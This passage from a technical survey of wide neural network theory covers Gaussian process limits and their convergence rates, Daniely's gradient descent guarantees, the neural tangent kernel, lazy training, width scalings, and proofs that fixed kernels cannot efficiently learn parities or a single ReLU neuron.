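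Their proof goes through the program line by line. Given everything the program has computed so far, a reused matrix is still Gaussian, but with a new mean and covariance. These depend only on inner products between earlier vectors, which the previous steps have shown to be close to their limits. Since a program can express convolutional layers with shared weights, the theorem fills a gap that Daniely and colleagues left. However, the theorem doesn't specify how its constant depends on the program, so it can't be used to calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

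For fully connected networks, the distribution of the output converges faster, at a rate of $1/r$. This may seem to conflict with an error of $1/\sqrt r$ in the kernel values, but they are different quantities. The kernel of one random network is too high or too low by about $1/\sqrt r$. Over many random networks, these errors largely cancel, and the distribution of outputs changes only in proportion to their variance. For a chain of ReLU layers, the average fourth power of the output at one input is

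$$3\Big(1+\frac5r\Big)^D,$$

compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. At width 1,000 and depth 5, it is 3.08, even though the mean square of the last hidden layer typically varies by 16% from one network to another. Someone who trains the last layer of a single network has to deal with the larger error.

Agazzi and colleagues also measured the convergence by simulating 5,000 random networks at each width. In fully connected, recurrent and residual networks, the distance to the limit shrank at a rate between $1/\sqrt r$ and $1/r$. Sampling noise dominates above a width of about 70, so the simulations confirm convergence but not its exact rate.

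Other recent bounds relax the assumption of Gaussian weights. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves a rate of $1/\sqrt r$, with explicit constants, for fully connected networks whose independent weights have enough finite moments. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also gives explicit bounds for non-Gaussian weights. The weight distribution still has some effect on the limiting kernel, because the input dimension stays fixed as the network grows. If the weights aren't Gaussian, the pre-activations in the first hidden layer never become Gaussian, and the dual activation therefore applies only from the second hidden layer on.

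*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) extends the bounds from a finite list of inputs to whole functions, for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks of fixed depth, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues proved that the network and its derivatives with respect to the input are both close to the Gaussian limit, according to *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026). *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation after training, for networks with one hidden layer.

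### When the limit is not Gaussian

The output fails to become Gaussian when the empirical kernel stays random however large the network gets. In the simplest case, one ReLU layer has only $k$ neurons while all the others become infinitely wide. The mean square of that layer's activations is an average of only $k$ terms, so it stays random, and later layers pass its random value on to the output. The average fourth power of the output is then $3(1+5/k)$, or 4.5 for $k=10$. Once the narrow layer's weights are fixed, the layers above it still behave like a Gaussian process, but its kernel differs from one network to the next.

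Depth can have the same effect. If the depth $D$ grows in proportion to the width $r$, with $D=cr$, the variance of the mean square in a ReLU network approaches $e^{5c}-1$ instead of zero, so the ratio of depth to width matters more than either number alone. The mean square is a product of many independent factors, so its logarithm becomes Gaussian, with variance $5c$. With one layer for every ten neurons of width, $c=0.1$ and the average fourth power of the output is about 4.9.

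For general Lipschitz activations and non-Gaussian weights, Celli proves that the limit stays Gaussian if the depth $D$ grows no faster than $(\log r)^{1/3}$, where $r$ is the width. Doubling the depth therefore means raising the width to the eighth power. In some special cases, including Gaussian ReLU networks with a single input, Celli obtains an error of order $D/r$, which agrees with the exact formula for the ReLU. Celli acknowledges that the stricter restriction on depth comes from the general proof.

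Attention layers are a more practical exception. An attention layer scores each pair of positions in a sequence by taking the inner product of two vectors of $n$ numbers and dividing it by $\sqrt n$. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at each position is a weighted average over all positions. With random parameters, the terms of the inner product have mean zero, so dividing by $\sqrt n$ leaves a random score of about the same size at any width. All $n$ coordinates of the output share the same attention weights, so averaging over coordinates doesn't remove this randomness.

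Sakai and colleagues derived the exact infinite-width limit for a single attention layer. The scores become Gaussian, and the output is Gaussian once the scores are fixed, but its overall distribution has heavier tails. For a layer with one head (one set of attention weights per position) and four uncorrelated positions of variance 1, the mean square of the output is the sum of the four squared attention weights. This sum ranges from 0.25, if the weights are equal, to 1, if a single position gets all the weight. Two such random layers have different kernels even at infinite width. In simulations with two heads, the output distribution moved steadily closer to the predicted non-Gaussian limit as the width increased from 16 to 1,024.

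There are two ways to restore a Gaussian limit. Hron and colleagues let the number of heads go to infinity, so that the random attention weights average out. The number of heads then serves as the width of the attention layer, but in practice it is much smaller than the width of other layers. Sakai and colleagues give a typical range of 1 to 128. Yang instead divides the inner products by $n$, and Agazzi and colleagues use the same scaling in their bound for attention. When the two vectors come from independent random matrices, all scores then shrink to zero, so every position gets equal weight regardless of similarity. For attention with the usual scaling and a fixed number of heads, no single kernel describes all wide random networks. Sakai and colleagues leave the extension to several layers open.

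## Proofs that gradient descent learns what the kernel can learn

In a wide random network, some choice of last layer nearly matches the best small-norm function in the kernel space. But training usually changes all the weights at once, which makes the problem non-convex. The hidden layers might also move away from their random starting point before the last layer has adapted to them. Daniely proved in 2017 that training all the weights still nearly matches the best small-norm function if the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough. His result was the first polynomial-time guarantee for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on networks with more than two layers. The closest earlier result, by Andoni and colleagues in 2014, covered only two-layer networks that learn polynomials by full gradient descent from Gaussian or uniform inputs.

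### The 2017 theorem

The theorem applies to the generic algorithm from the background section, except that the last layer starts at zero. The batches can be any size and the inputs can have any distribution, but the loss must be convex and 1-Lipschitz in the network's output.

For a ReLU skeleton of depth $D$, define

$$A=32^{D}\,(m_1+1)(m_2+1)\cdots(m_D+1),$$

where $m_i$ is the largest number of nodes that feed into any node at depth $i$. Apart from constants, the theorem requires

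- a step size of $\gamma/r$, with $\gamma\lesssim\epsilon/A$,
- a number of steps $T\gtrsim M^2/(\gamma\epsilon)$,
- a width $r\gtrsim (T\gamma)^2M^2A^2\log(|\mathcal S|/\epsilon\delta)/\epsilon^2+d$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, the network's expected loss at some step $t\le T$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best function of norm at most $M$ in the conjugate kernel's space. With the largest allowed $\gamma$ and the smallest allowed $T$, the requirements become roughly

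$$T\approx\frac{AM^2}{\epsilon^2},\qquad r\approx\frac{A^2M^6}{\epsilon^4}.$$

For $C$-bounded activations, $16C^2$ replaces the 32 in $A$, and the width has an extra factor of $C^4$. For fully connected skeletons, $A$ is polynomial in the input size $n$ up to a depth of about $\log n$. The same holds if a small number of layers, fixed as $n$ grows, are convolutional.

### Why the hidden layers do no harm

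The result of the previous section implies that the random network very probably has a good last layer $W^*$, whose weights have total length at most about $M/\sqrt r$. We still need to show that $W^*$ remains good after gradient descent changes the hidden layers' weights.

Daniely bounds the gradient with respect to the hidden weights by $\alpha\sqrt r$, where $\alpha^2$ is at most about $A$. A step of size $\gamma/r$ therefore moves the hidden weights by at most $\gamma\alpha/\sqrt r$, and $T$ steps move them by at most $T\gamma\alpha/\sqrt r$. The last hidden layer's list of outputs changes by at most $\alpha\sqrt r$ times that distance, or $T\gamma\alpha^2$. Multiplying by the length of $W^*$ shows that the predictions made with $W^*$ change by at most

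$$\frac{MT\gamma\alpha^2}{\sqrt r}.$$

The width condition makes this smaller than $\epsilon$. Individual weights move very little because there are so many of them to share the work.

The last layer now faces a slightly different convex problem at each step, because the hidden layers beneath it keep changing. Fortunately, the distance argument from the background section doesn't need the problems to be identical. It only needs each one to be convex, and $W^*$ to do well on all of them. With a squared distance of $M^2/r$ at the start and gradients of length at most $\alpha\sqrt r/2$, the average excess loss over $W^*$ is at most

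$$\frac{M^2}{2\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma\alpha^2}{8}.$$

Each term is at most $\epsilon$ if $\gamma\le8\epsilon/\alpha^2$ and $T\ge M^2/(2\gamma\epsilon)$. Adding the $\epsilon$ from the movement of the hidden layers gives $3\epsilon$, and rescaling $\epsilon$ gives the theorem. This bound is on an average over the steps, so at least one step satisfies it. One could find a good step by testing the network on held-out data.

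The proof treats any movement of the hidden layers as a disturbance. Freezing them would give the same guarantee with a narrower network. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, point out that many proofs from this period work this way. Such proofs show that a network can learn whatever random features can learn, so they can't explain how it learns anything else.

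### Starting from a random last layer

Daniely's guarantee is weaker when the last layer also starts at random values, as it does in practice. A random last layer has length about 1 for each output, far more than the $M/\sqrt r$ of $W^*$. The first term of the bound above becomes about $r/(2\gamma T)$, so reducing it to about $\epsilon$ would require $\gamma T$ of order $r/\epsilon$. But the hidden layers stay close to their starting point only while $\gamma T$ is below about $\sqrt r$.

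Daniely therefore uses a different argument for classification into $k$ classes with the logistic loss and $C$-bounded activations. It assumes that some function of norm $M$ in the kernel space scores the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class on all examples. As long as the network misclassifies more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples, moving the last layer towards that function reduces the loss at a substantial rate. The loss can't fall below zero, so the error rate must eventually drop to about $\epsilon$.

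The steps must be smaller than before, with $\gamma\lesssim\epsilon^2/(M^2B^2)$, where $B$ is defined like $A$ but with $64C^2$ in place of the 32. The number of steps grows to about $B^2M^4\log k/\epsilon^4$. The theorem guarantees success with a probability of only $1/4$, but repeating the training independently with fresh weights and data can raise the chance that at least one run succeeds. The chance that 20 runs all fail is at most about 0.3%. The theorem does not cover the ReLU or tasks where even the best function makes mistakes.

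### Polynomials, logical formulas and continuous functions

Daniely uses the theorem to derive a guarantee for polynomials. It applies to fully connected networks with biases and depth between 2 and $\log n$, in the standard setting with a zero last layer. A polynomial number of neurons and steps is enough to compete with the best polynomial of constant degree whose coefficients are at most polynomially large in $n$. This works because the squared norm of a product of $k$ coordinates is at most of order $n^k$.

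The sign of a polynomial can also express logical formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. Each term can be written as a product of factors like $(1+x_i)/2$ and $(1-x_j)/2$, which equals 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products, minus $\tfrac12$, is positive exactly when the formula is true. If every term has at most $k$ variables, this polynomial has degree at most $k$.

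If instead there are only $t$ terms, but each may be long, the number of violated conditions in each term is a polynomial of degree 1. The product of these $t$ polynomials has degree $t$ and is zero exactly when some term is true. The theorem therefore covers DNF formulas with a constant number of terms, or with a constant number of variables per term. These classes are a considerable part of what efficient algorithms were known to learn at the time. The theorem does not cover some classes that other algorithms can learn, including parities (products of an arbitrary subset of the coordinates) and decision lists.

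A second corollary is that gradient descent learns any continuous function on the sphere to any accuracy, if the network is wide enough and trained for long enough with small enough steps. This follows because polynomials can approximate any such function, and if the network has biases, the kernel space contains polynomials of every degree. Classical approximation theorems showed only that suitable weights exist, whereas this corollary shows that gradient descent finds them. But it gives no useful limit on the width or training time needed.

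### How large the network has to be

The polynomial bounds are enormous in practice. For one hidden layer, Yehudai and Shamir prove a version with explicit constants. With the hinge loss and an activation that is 1-Lipschitz, it requires

$$r\ge\frac{64M^6}{\epsilon^4},\qquad T=\frac{4M^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 40,000 steps and 640 billion neurons. A product of three out of 100 coordinates has a squared norm of 42 million under one ReLU layer with biases, so the factor $M^6$ alone is about $7\times10^{22}$. Depth also increases the required width, which grows with $A^2$. For five fully connected ReLU layers on 100 coordinates, $A$ is about $5.4\times10^{10}$.

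Daniely gives a fairer comparison, ignoring constants and measuring how much a network of a given size can provably learn. Here, the capacity of a class of learning problems is the smallest number of examples with which some algorithm can solve every problem in the class, where solving a problem means getting at most 10% of new examples wrong, with probability at least 90%. For a class of functions, the capacity is, up to a constant factor, the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's richness.

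The functions that a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ inputs and $n$ hidden neurons can compute form a class with capacity of order $n^2$, in line with the network's roughly $n^2$ weights, but the 2017 theorem covers a class with capacity of order only $n^{1/3}$. This exponent follows from the width condition. If we treat the input as a single unit vector, $A$ is a constant, so $n$ neurons are enough for norms up to about $n^{1/6}$. Learning all functions of norm $M$ takes about $M^2$ examples, and setting $M = n^{1/6}$ gives $n^{1/3}$.

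With $n=1{,}000$, the two capacities are about 10 and a million, ignoring constants, so the theorem accounts for a tiny part of what the network can express. The bounds could be loose, or gradient descent may be unable to learn most of the rest. The hardness results from the background section don't settle which explanation is right. Daniely challenged readers to prove that gradient descent on this architecture learns some class whose capacity grows faster than $n$.

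### The neural tangent kernel

To get more out of the network, a proof has to use the hidden weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that describes training all the layers together. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $\nabla f(x)$ its gradient with respect to all the weights. A small gradient step on an example $x'$ moves the weights along $\nabla f(x')$. To first order, the output at another input $x$ then changes in proportion to

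$$\Theta(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x')\rangle.$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a correction at $x'$ affects the output at $x$. For training on $N$ examples with half the mean squared error and very small steps, the output follows

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

The equation holds for any differentiable network, but in general $\Theta$ changes along with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. First, $\Theta$ at initialisation converges to a fixed kernel that doesn't depend on the particular random weights. Second, $\Theta$ stays at that kernel during training for any fixed length of time. The second theorem assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues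 think the assumption is unnecessary.

With a fixed $\Theta$, the equation is linear. The training errors split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the table of kernel values, and a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t/N}$. Components with small eigenvalues, which often contain much of the noise, take much longer to shrink than those with large eigenvalues, and Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early. They also used the theory of dual activations to prove that, for inputs on the sphere and any activation that isn't a polynomial, the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalues, so the training error goes to zero.

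### The formula for one hidden layer

For one hidden layer, the tangent kernel follows directly from the dual activation. Write the network as

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt r}\sum_{j=1}^r u_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

with independent standard Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, and let $\rho=\langle x,x'\rangle$. The derivative with respect to $u_j$ is $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt r$, so the output weights contribute

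$$\frac1r\sum_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')\ \to\ \hat\sigma(\rho).$$

The gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $u_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt r$. The hidden weights therefore contribute

$$\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}r\sum_j u_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')\ \to\ \rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho),$$

because the mean of $u_j^2$ is 1 and the dual of $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the dual of $\sigma$. Altogether,

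$$\Theta(\rho)=\hat\sigma(\rho)+\rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho).$$

The first term is the conjugate kernel, which describes training the output weights alone. The second comes from training the hidden weights. For the normalised ReLU, $\hat\sigma'(\rho)=1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which gives the following values.

| $\rho$ | Conjugate kernel $\hat\sigma(\rho)$ | Hidden weights $\rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho)$ | Tangent kernel | Tangent kernel, normalised |
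|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 1.680 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.333 | 0.942 | 0.471 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
| −0.5 | 0.109 | −0.167 | −0.058 | −0.029 |

The normalised tangent kernel falls faster as the inputs move apart, so its small-norm functions can vary more between nearby inputs. The power series explains this. If $\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_k b_k\rho^k$, then

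$$\Theta(\rho)=\sum_k(k+1)\,b_k\,\rho^k.$$

The tangent kernel contains the same powers as the conjugate kernel, but gives more weight to the high ones. After normalising the ReLU's tangent kernel, the coefficient of $\rho^k$ is $(k+1)/2$ times its value in the conjugate kernel. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, this reduces the squared norm of a product of four from 314 million to about 126 million. Without biases, products of three coordinates are still missing. So for one hidden layer, training all the weights reduces the squared norm of complicated functions by a modest factor, but doesn't add any new products of coordinates.

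In a chain of fully connected layers, with $\kappa_\ell$ as the conjugate kernel after $\ell$ layers, the same calculation gives

$$\Theta_{\ell+1}=\kappa_{\ell+1}+\Theta_\ell\;\hat\sigma'(\kappa_\ell),\qquad \Theta_0=\kappa_0=\rho.$$

For identical inputs, each ReLU layer adds 1 to the tangent kernel, so the last layer's share is $1/(D+1)$ after $D$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers and $\rho=0.5$, the normalised tangent kernel is 0.450 and the conjugate kernel is 0.684.

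Daniely's 2017 theorem also covers training all the weights, but its kernel is the conjugate kernel because the last layer starts at zero. The gradient with respect to every hidden weight passes through the output weights, so it is also zero at the start. The network's tangent kernel at initialisation is therefore exactly $r$ times its empirical kernel.

### A nearly optimal network size

Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, makes the size of the output weights adjustable. The neurons come in pairs with identical incoming weights and output weights of $B$ and $-B$, so the network's output is exactly zero at the start. Here $B$ is simply a positive number. After dividing by $B^2$, the tangent kernel is

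$$\rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho)+\frac{\hat\sigma(\rho)}{B^2}.$$

The conjugate kernel dominates when $B$ is small, and only the hidden weights matter when $B$ is large. Daniely chooses $B$ large enough that training the network is almost equivalent to training a linear predictor on fixed random features.

Each feature, $\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$, is a vector with $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the input dimension. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, one such vector is as useful as $d$ separate random features. Daniely measures the spread with a number $R$, defined so that the mean square of the input in any direction is at most $R^2/d$. Uniform inputs on the sphere have $R=1$, while a distribution concentrated on one point has $R=\sqrt d$. With $q$ pairs of neurons and a 1-Lipschitz loss, the excess loss of the linear predictor is at most

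$$\frac{RCM}{\sqrt{qd}}+\frac{CM}{\sqrt T},$$

where $C$ bounds $|\sigma'|$ and $M$ is the norm in the space of the kernel $\rho\,\hat\sigma'(\rho)$.

For the ordinary ReLU, $C=1$. With uniform inputs in 100 dimensions, $M=10$ and a target of 0.1, $qd=40{,}000$ and $T=40{,}000$ are enough. That means 400 pairs, or 800 neurons, compared with 640 billion in the earlier calculation. The two norms refer to different kernels, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows how loose the first bounds were.

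A network with $n$ inputs and $n$ hidden neurons can cover norms up to almost $n$, so its capacity is nearly $n^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. By the 2017 definition, this appears to meet Daniely's challenge, at least for well-spread inputs and the paired initialisation. The same method shows that a network can memorise any fixed fraction of $m$ random labelled points with about $m$ weights, again apart from logarithmic factors, while the best earlier results needed about $m^2$. Daniely left open whether the result extends to ordinary random initialisation and to deeper networks.

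These savings come from making the network behave even more like a kernel method. With large output weights, tiny changes in the hidden weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change.

### How output scale keeps the kernel fixed

The same effect can occur in almost any model, not only in wide neural networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call it lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. It happens when the model can fit the data before its gradient changes noticeably, and the simplest way to achieve it is to multiply the model's output by a large number $\alpha$.

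A model with a single weight $w$ and output $\alpha(w^2-1)$ shows why. Training starts at $w=1$, where the output is zero, and reaches the target output of 1 at $w=\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative, $4\alpha^2w^2$, so training multiplies it by $1+1/\alpha$. The kernel doubles when $\alpha=1$ but grows by only 1% when $\alpha=100$. In the second case, a straight-line approximation of the model around $w=1$ would have given nearly the same result.

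Chizat and colleagues prove that, for general models whose output starts at zero, the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$ over a fixed training time, and the output differs from that of the linear approximation by the same order. For the squared loss, their bound on this difference also grows with the square of the number of steps, so longer training may need a larger $\alpha$ to remain lazy.

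Increasing the initial weights has a similar effect. In a bias-free ReLU network with $q$ layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. The network therefore becomes lazier as its initial weights grow, provided the initial output stays small, for example because paired neurons cancel each other's outputs.

Width matters because it usually changes the scale implicitly. Chizat and colleagues show that when a two-layer network multiplies the sum of its $m$ neurons' contributions by $1/\sqrt m$, training becomes lazy as $m$ grows. With a factor of $1/m$, training doesn't become lazy, because each neuron has to move a substantial distance to change the output. In their simulations, the data came from a network with three hidden neurons and 100 inputs. Wide networks generalised poorly with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, but their test error stayed close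 to zero with $1/m$.

### Learning rates and the two kinds of limit

The learning rate has to be scaled with width too. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the ways to scale the multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial variance of those weights and the learning rate as powers of the width $n$. If the learning rate is too large, the network's values blow up as $n$ grows. If it is too small, the output in the limit doesn't change in any fixed number of steps. Every combination in between has an infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu prove that in each such limit, either the last hidden layer's representation changes during training or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

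The table gives the sizes for one hidden layer, leaving out constants. In all three rows, one step changes the output by an amount that stays roughly fixed as the width grows.

| Scaling | Output | Learning rate | Change in a hidden neuron's pre-activation per step | The same for $n=10{,}000$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\sum_j u_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with $u_j$ of size $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | 0.000001 | conjugate kernel |
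| Tangent kernel | $\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_j u_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with $u_j$ of size 1 | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | tangent kernel |
| Mean field | $\frac1n\sum_j u_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with $u_j$ of size 1 | $n$ | 1 | 1 | feature learning |

In the standard scaling, a learning rate above order $1/n$ makes a wide network unstable, and a rate of order $1/n$ leads to a kernel limit. Daniely's 2017 theorem uses a step size of $\gamma/r$, which is of the same order, so by this classification it is in the kernel regime.

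For deeper networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrisation. The last layer's weights start $\sqrt n$ times smaller than usual, and the layers have different effective learning rates, chosen so that every layer changes as much as possible without diverging. For one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. In any feature-learning limit, the network's output is exactly zero at the start of training. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, which rescale the gradient before each step. A non-linear "operator regime" then replaces the kernel regime, and again no limit is in both this regime and the feature-learning regime.

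The classification matters in practice for pretraining, where a network learns a representation from one dataset and then applies it to another task. In a kernel limit, the last hidden layer after pretraining is essentially the same as a random one, so pretraining has no benefit. But these results assume infinite width and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. A standard network of ordinary size can still learn features, and how much its kernel changes has to be measured.

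### Two guarantees from 2026

Theorists still use the kernel regime to transfer results from kernel methods to networks. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) study problems, such as some in causal inference, in which the result of one regression enters the loss of another. They use the known result that kernel regression, stopped at the right time, learns smooth functions at the best possible rate. They show that a wide two-layer ReLU network stays close to kernel regression with the tangent kernel throughout training.

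With $N$ examples and $p$-dimensional inputs, the network's mean squared error is at most of order

$$N^{-s(p+1)/(s(p+1)+p)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any method can achieve for these targets. The number $s$ describes how smooth the target is relative to the kernel space, and functions in the space itself have $s=1$. For $p=2$ and $s=1$, the error falls like $N^{-0.6}$, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes about 46 times as many examples. For $p=100$ and $s=1$, the exponent is still about 0.5, but the assumption has become much stronger. On a simple domain such as a ball, $s=1$ means having $(p+1)/2$ derivatives with finite mean square, which is 1.5 derivatives for $p=2$ and 50.5 for $p=100$.

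The guarantee has several other assumptions:

- Inputs and labels are bounded, and the inputs have a bounded density that stays above some positive level on at least a small ball.
- The width is at least some polynomial in $N$.
- Neurons start in cancelling pairs, with the $1/\sqrt m$ output scaling for $m$ neurons.
- Training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps and stops at a time that depends on $s$.
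- The final predictor is set to zero in rare cases where the network may have left the kernel regime.

In practice, one would have to choose the stopping time without knowing $s$. El Khoury and colleagues also ran simulations outside the kernel regime, with the $1/m$ scaling and different sizes of initial weights. Small initial weights, which let the networks learn features, gave the lowest test losses for both regressions. The losses rose as the weights grew and the networks became lazy, which is the kind of training the proof covers.

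In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) use the tangent kernel to prove that a network can carry out an algorithm without errors. The algorithms run on a graph, such as a road map or a computer network. In each round, every node updates its memory and exchanges messages with its neighbours. Breadth-first search and the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm work this way.

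The researchers train fully connected networks on the instructions for a single node, encoded as blocks of bits, then use the average prediction of many networks at every node of the graph. In the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel determines the average trained network's prediction for every input, including combinations of bits that never appeared in training. Each network deviates from this prediction because of its random initial weights, and averaging reduces the deviation. After each round, a threshold turns the outputs back into exact bits. As long as every output is on the right side of the threshold, no error carries over to the next round.

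The number of training examples grows linearly with the size of a node's memory and messages, and with the square of the largest number of neighbours. The number of networks to average grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and nodes. But the proof requires infinitely wide networks, a limit on each node's memory and number of neighbours, and an encoding that makes different bit patterns within a block orthogonal. The training data also contain the algorithm's instructions, so the network learns to execute a known algorithm rather than discover one from examples of inputs and final answers.

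## Proofs of what no fixed kernel can learn efficiently

The guarantees for gradient descent so far cover only functions with a moderate norm in some kernel space. A better kernel can help with any one function, but some families of functions are so varied that no single kernel works well for all of them. To prove this, one counts how many different targets a fixed set of features can approximate. Such proofs don't show that neural networks do any better, and gradient descent on networks also fails on the simplest hard family. A theorem that separates networks from kernels needs a family of targets that no fixed set of features can approximate efficiently, but whose gradients are still informative enough for a network to learn them.

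### Counting parities

The simplest hard family consists of the parities $x_S$, the products of the coordinates in a set $S$, for inputs in $\{-1,1\}^n$. If the inputs are uniform, the expected product of two different parities is zero, because some coordinate appears in only one of them and averages to zero. The $2^n$ parities therefore form an orthonormal basis, and every function $g$ satisfies

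$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb E\, g(x)\,x_S\big)^2=\mathbb E\, g(x)^2.$$

A function with mean square 1 can have a correlation of $\tfrac12$ or more with at most four parities.

Suppose a learner has $N$ features, chosen before it sees the target, and can combine them with any weights. The best combination captures some share $p_S$ of the parity $x_S$, which leaves a squared error of $1-p_S$. Applying the identity to $N$ orthonormal functions that span the features shows that the shares $p_S$ add up to at most $N$. There are $\binom nk$ parities of $k$ coordinates, so their average squared error is at least

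$$1-\frac{N}{\binom nk}.$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

The same bound holds for kernels with infinitely many features, with $m$, the number of training examples, in place of $N$. This is because the trained predictor is a weighted sum of the $m$ functions $\kappa(x_i,\cdot)$, which don't depend on the labels. For $n=100$ and $k=10$ there are $1.7\times10^{13}$ parities, so every kernel method needs about 8.7 trillion examples to halve the average error.

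The same limitation applies to norms. Under a normalised kernel with feature map $\Phi$, the correlation of $f(x)=\langle v,\Phi(x)\rangle$ with $x_S$ is the inner product of $v$ with $\mathbb E\,\Phi(x)x_S$. By the identity, the squared lengths of these vectors add up to 1 over all $S$. If functions of norm at most $M$ approximate every parity of $k$ coordinates with squared error $\tfrac14$ or less, then $M^2\ge\tfrac14\binom nk$. A similar bound for fully connected skeletons followed from symmetry, but this one holds for every kernel. An architecture with windows can reduce the norm needed for some products, but only by increasing the norm needed for others.

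The same calculation applies to gradient descent. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on $S$ only through the correlation between $x_S$ and the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. The square of this correlation, averaged over the parities of $k$ coordinates, is at most $1/\binom nk$ times the derivative's mean square. For $n=100$ and $k=10$, the typical correlation is at most about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, which sampling noise hides unless there are trillions of examples.

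### A single ReLU neuron

Yehudai and Shamir found a target that gradient descent can learn but random features can't, and it consists of a single neuron. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the target is

$$y=\max(0,\ w^*\!\cdot x+b^*).$$

The learner uses $\sum_{i=1}^r u_if_i(x)$, where the features $f_i$ are random and don't depend on the target. Yehudai and Shamir prove that if the expected squared error is at most $\tfrac1{50}$, then

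$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$ and all sufficiently large $d$. Either the number of features or the largest weight must be exponential in the dimension. They conjecture that the limit on the weights is unnecessary.

The theorem has two versions. The first covers features that begin by multiplying the input by a random matrix whose rows are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, as a fully connected network can do. Its bound holds for every $w^*$ of the required length, because rotating the target makes no difference. The second allows any distribution of features, including those from convolutional networks and the functions $\kappa(x_i,\cdot)$ of a kernel method, but guarantees only that some hard $w^*$ exists. In both versions, the features' mean squares may grow exponentially with $d$, up to a limited rate.

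The proof starts from a zigzag function $\psi$ that resembles a sine wave. If $w$ is a random vector of length $d$, then any fixed function has an exponentially small average squared correlation with $\psi(w\cdot x)$. This is the same counting argument as before, with waves in different directions instead of parities. It follows that no moderate combination of the features can accurately approximate the whole wave. The wave is also a sum of $6d^2+1$ ReLU neurons and a constant, so accurate approximations of every neuron would add up to an accurate approximation of the wave. Therefore, at least one of the neurons can't be accurately approximated by a moderate combination of the features.

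Each neuron in the sum has to be very accurate, because the errors add up. This is why the theorem needs large target weights, with $\|w^*\|=d^3$ and $|b^*|\le 6d^4+1$. (The paper's introduction gives the length as $d^2$, and one step of the proof underestimates how the errors add up. Correcting that step makes $w^*$ about five times longer but doesn't change the conclusion.)

Because the weights are large, the theorem also shows only that random features can't efficiently reach very high relative accuracy. With $b^*=0$, the target's mean square is $d^6/2$, so a squared error of $\tfrac1{50}$ is a fraction $1/(25d^6)$ of it. For $d=100$, that is $4\times10^{-14}$. A rough approximation is easy, because a quadratic polynomial captures 98% of the mean square, as calculated from the coefficients of the ReLU's dual.

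This is also why the result is consistent with the guarantee for low-degree polynomials. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the squared error of the best degree-$k$ polynomial, as a fraction of the neuron's mean square, shrinks only like $k^{-3/2}$. Reducing that fraction to order $d^{-6}$ requires a degree of order $d^4$, and the network size in the polynomial guarantee grows exponentially with the degree.

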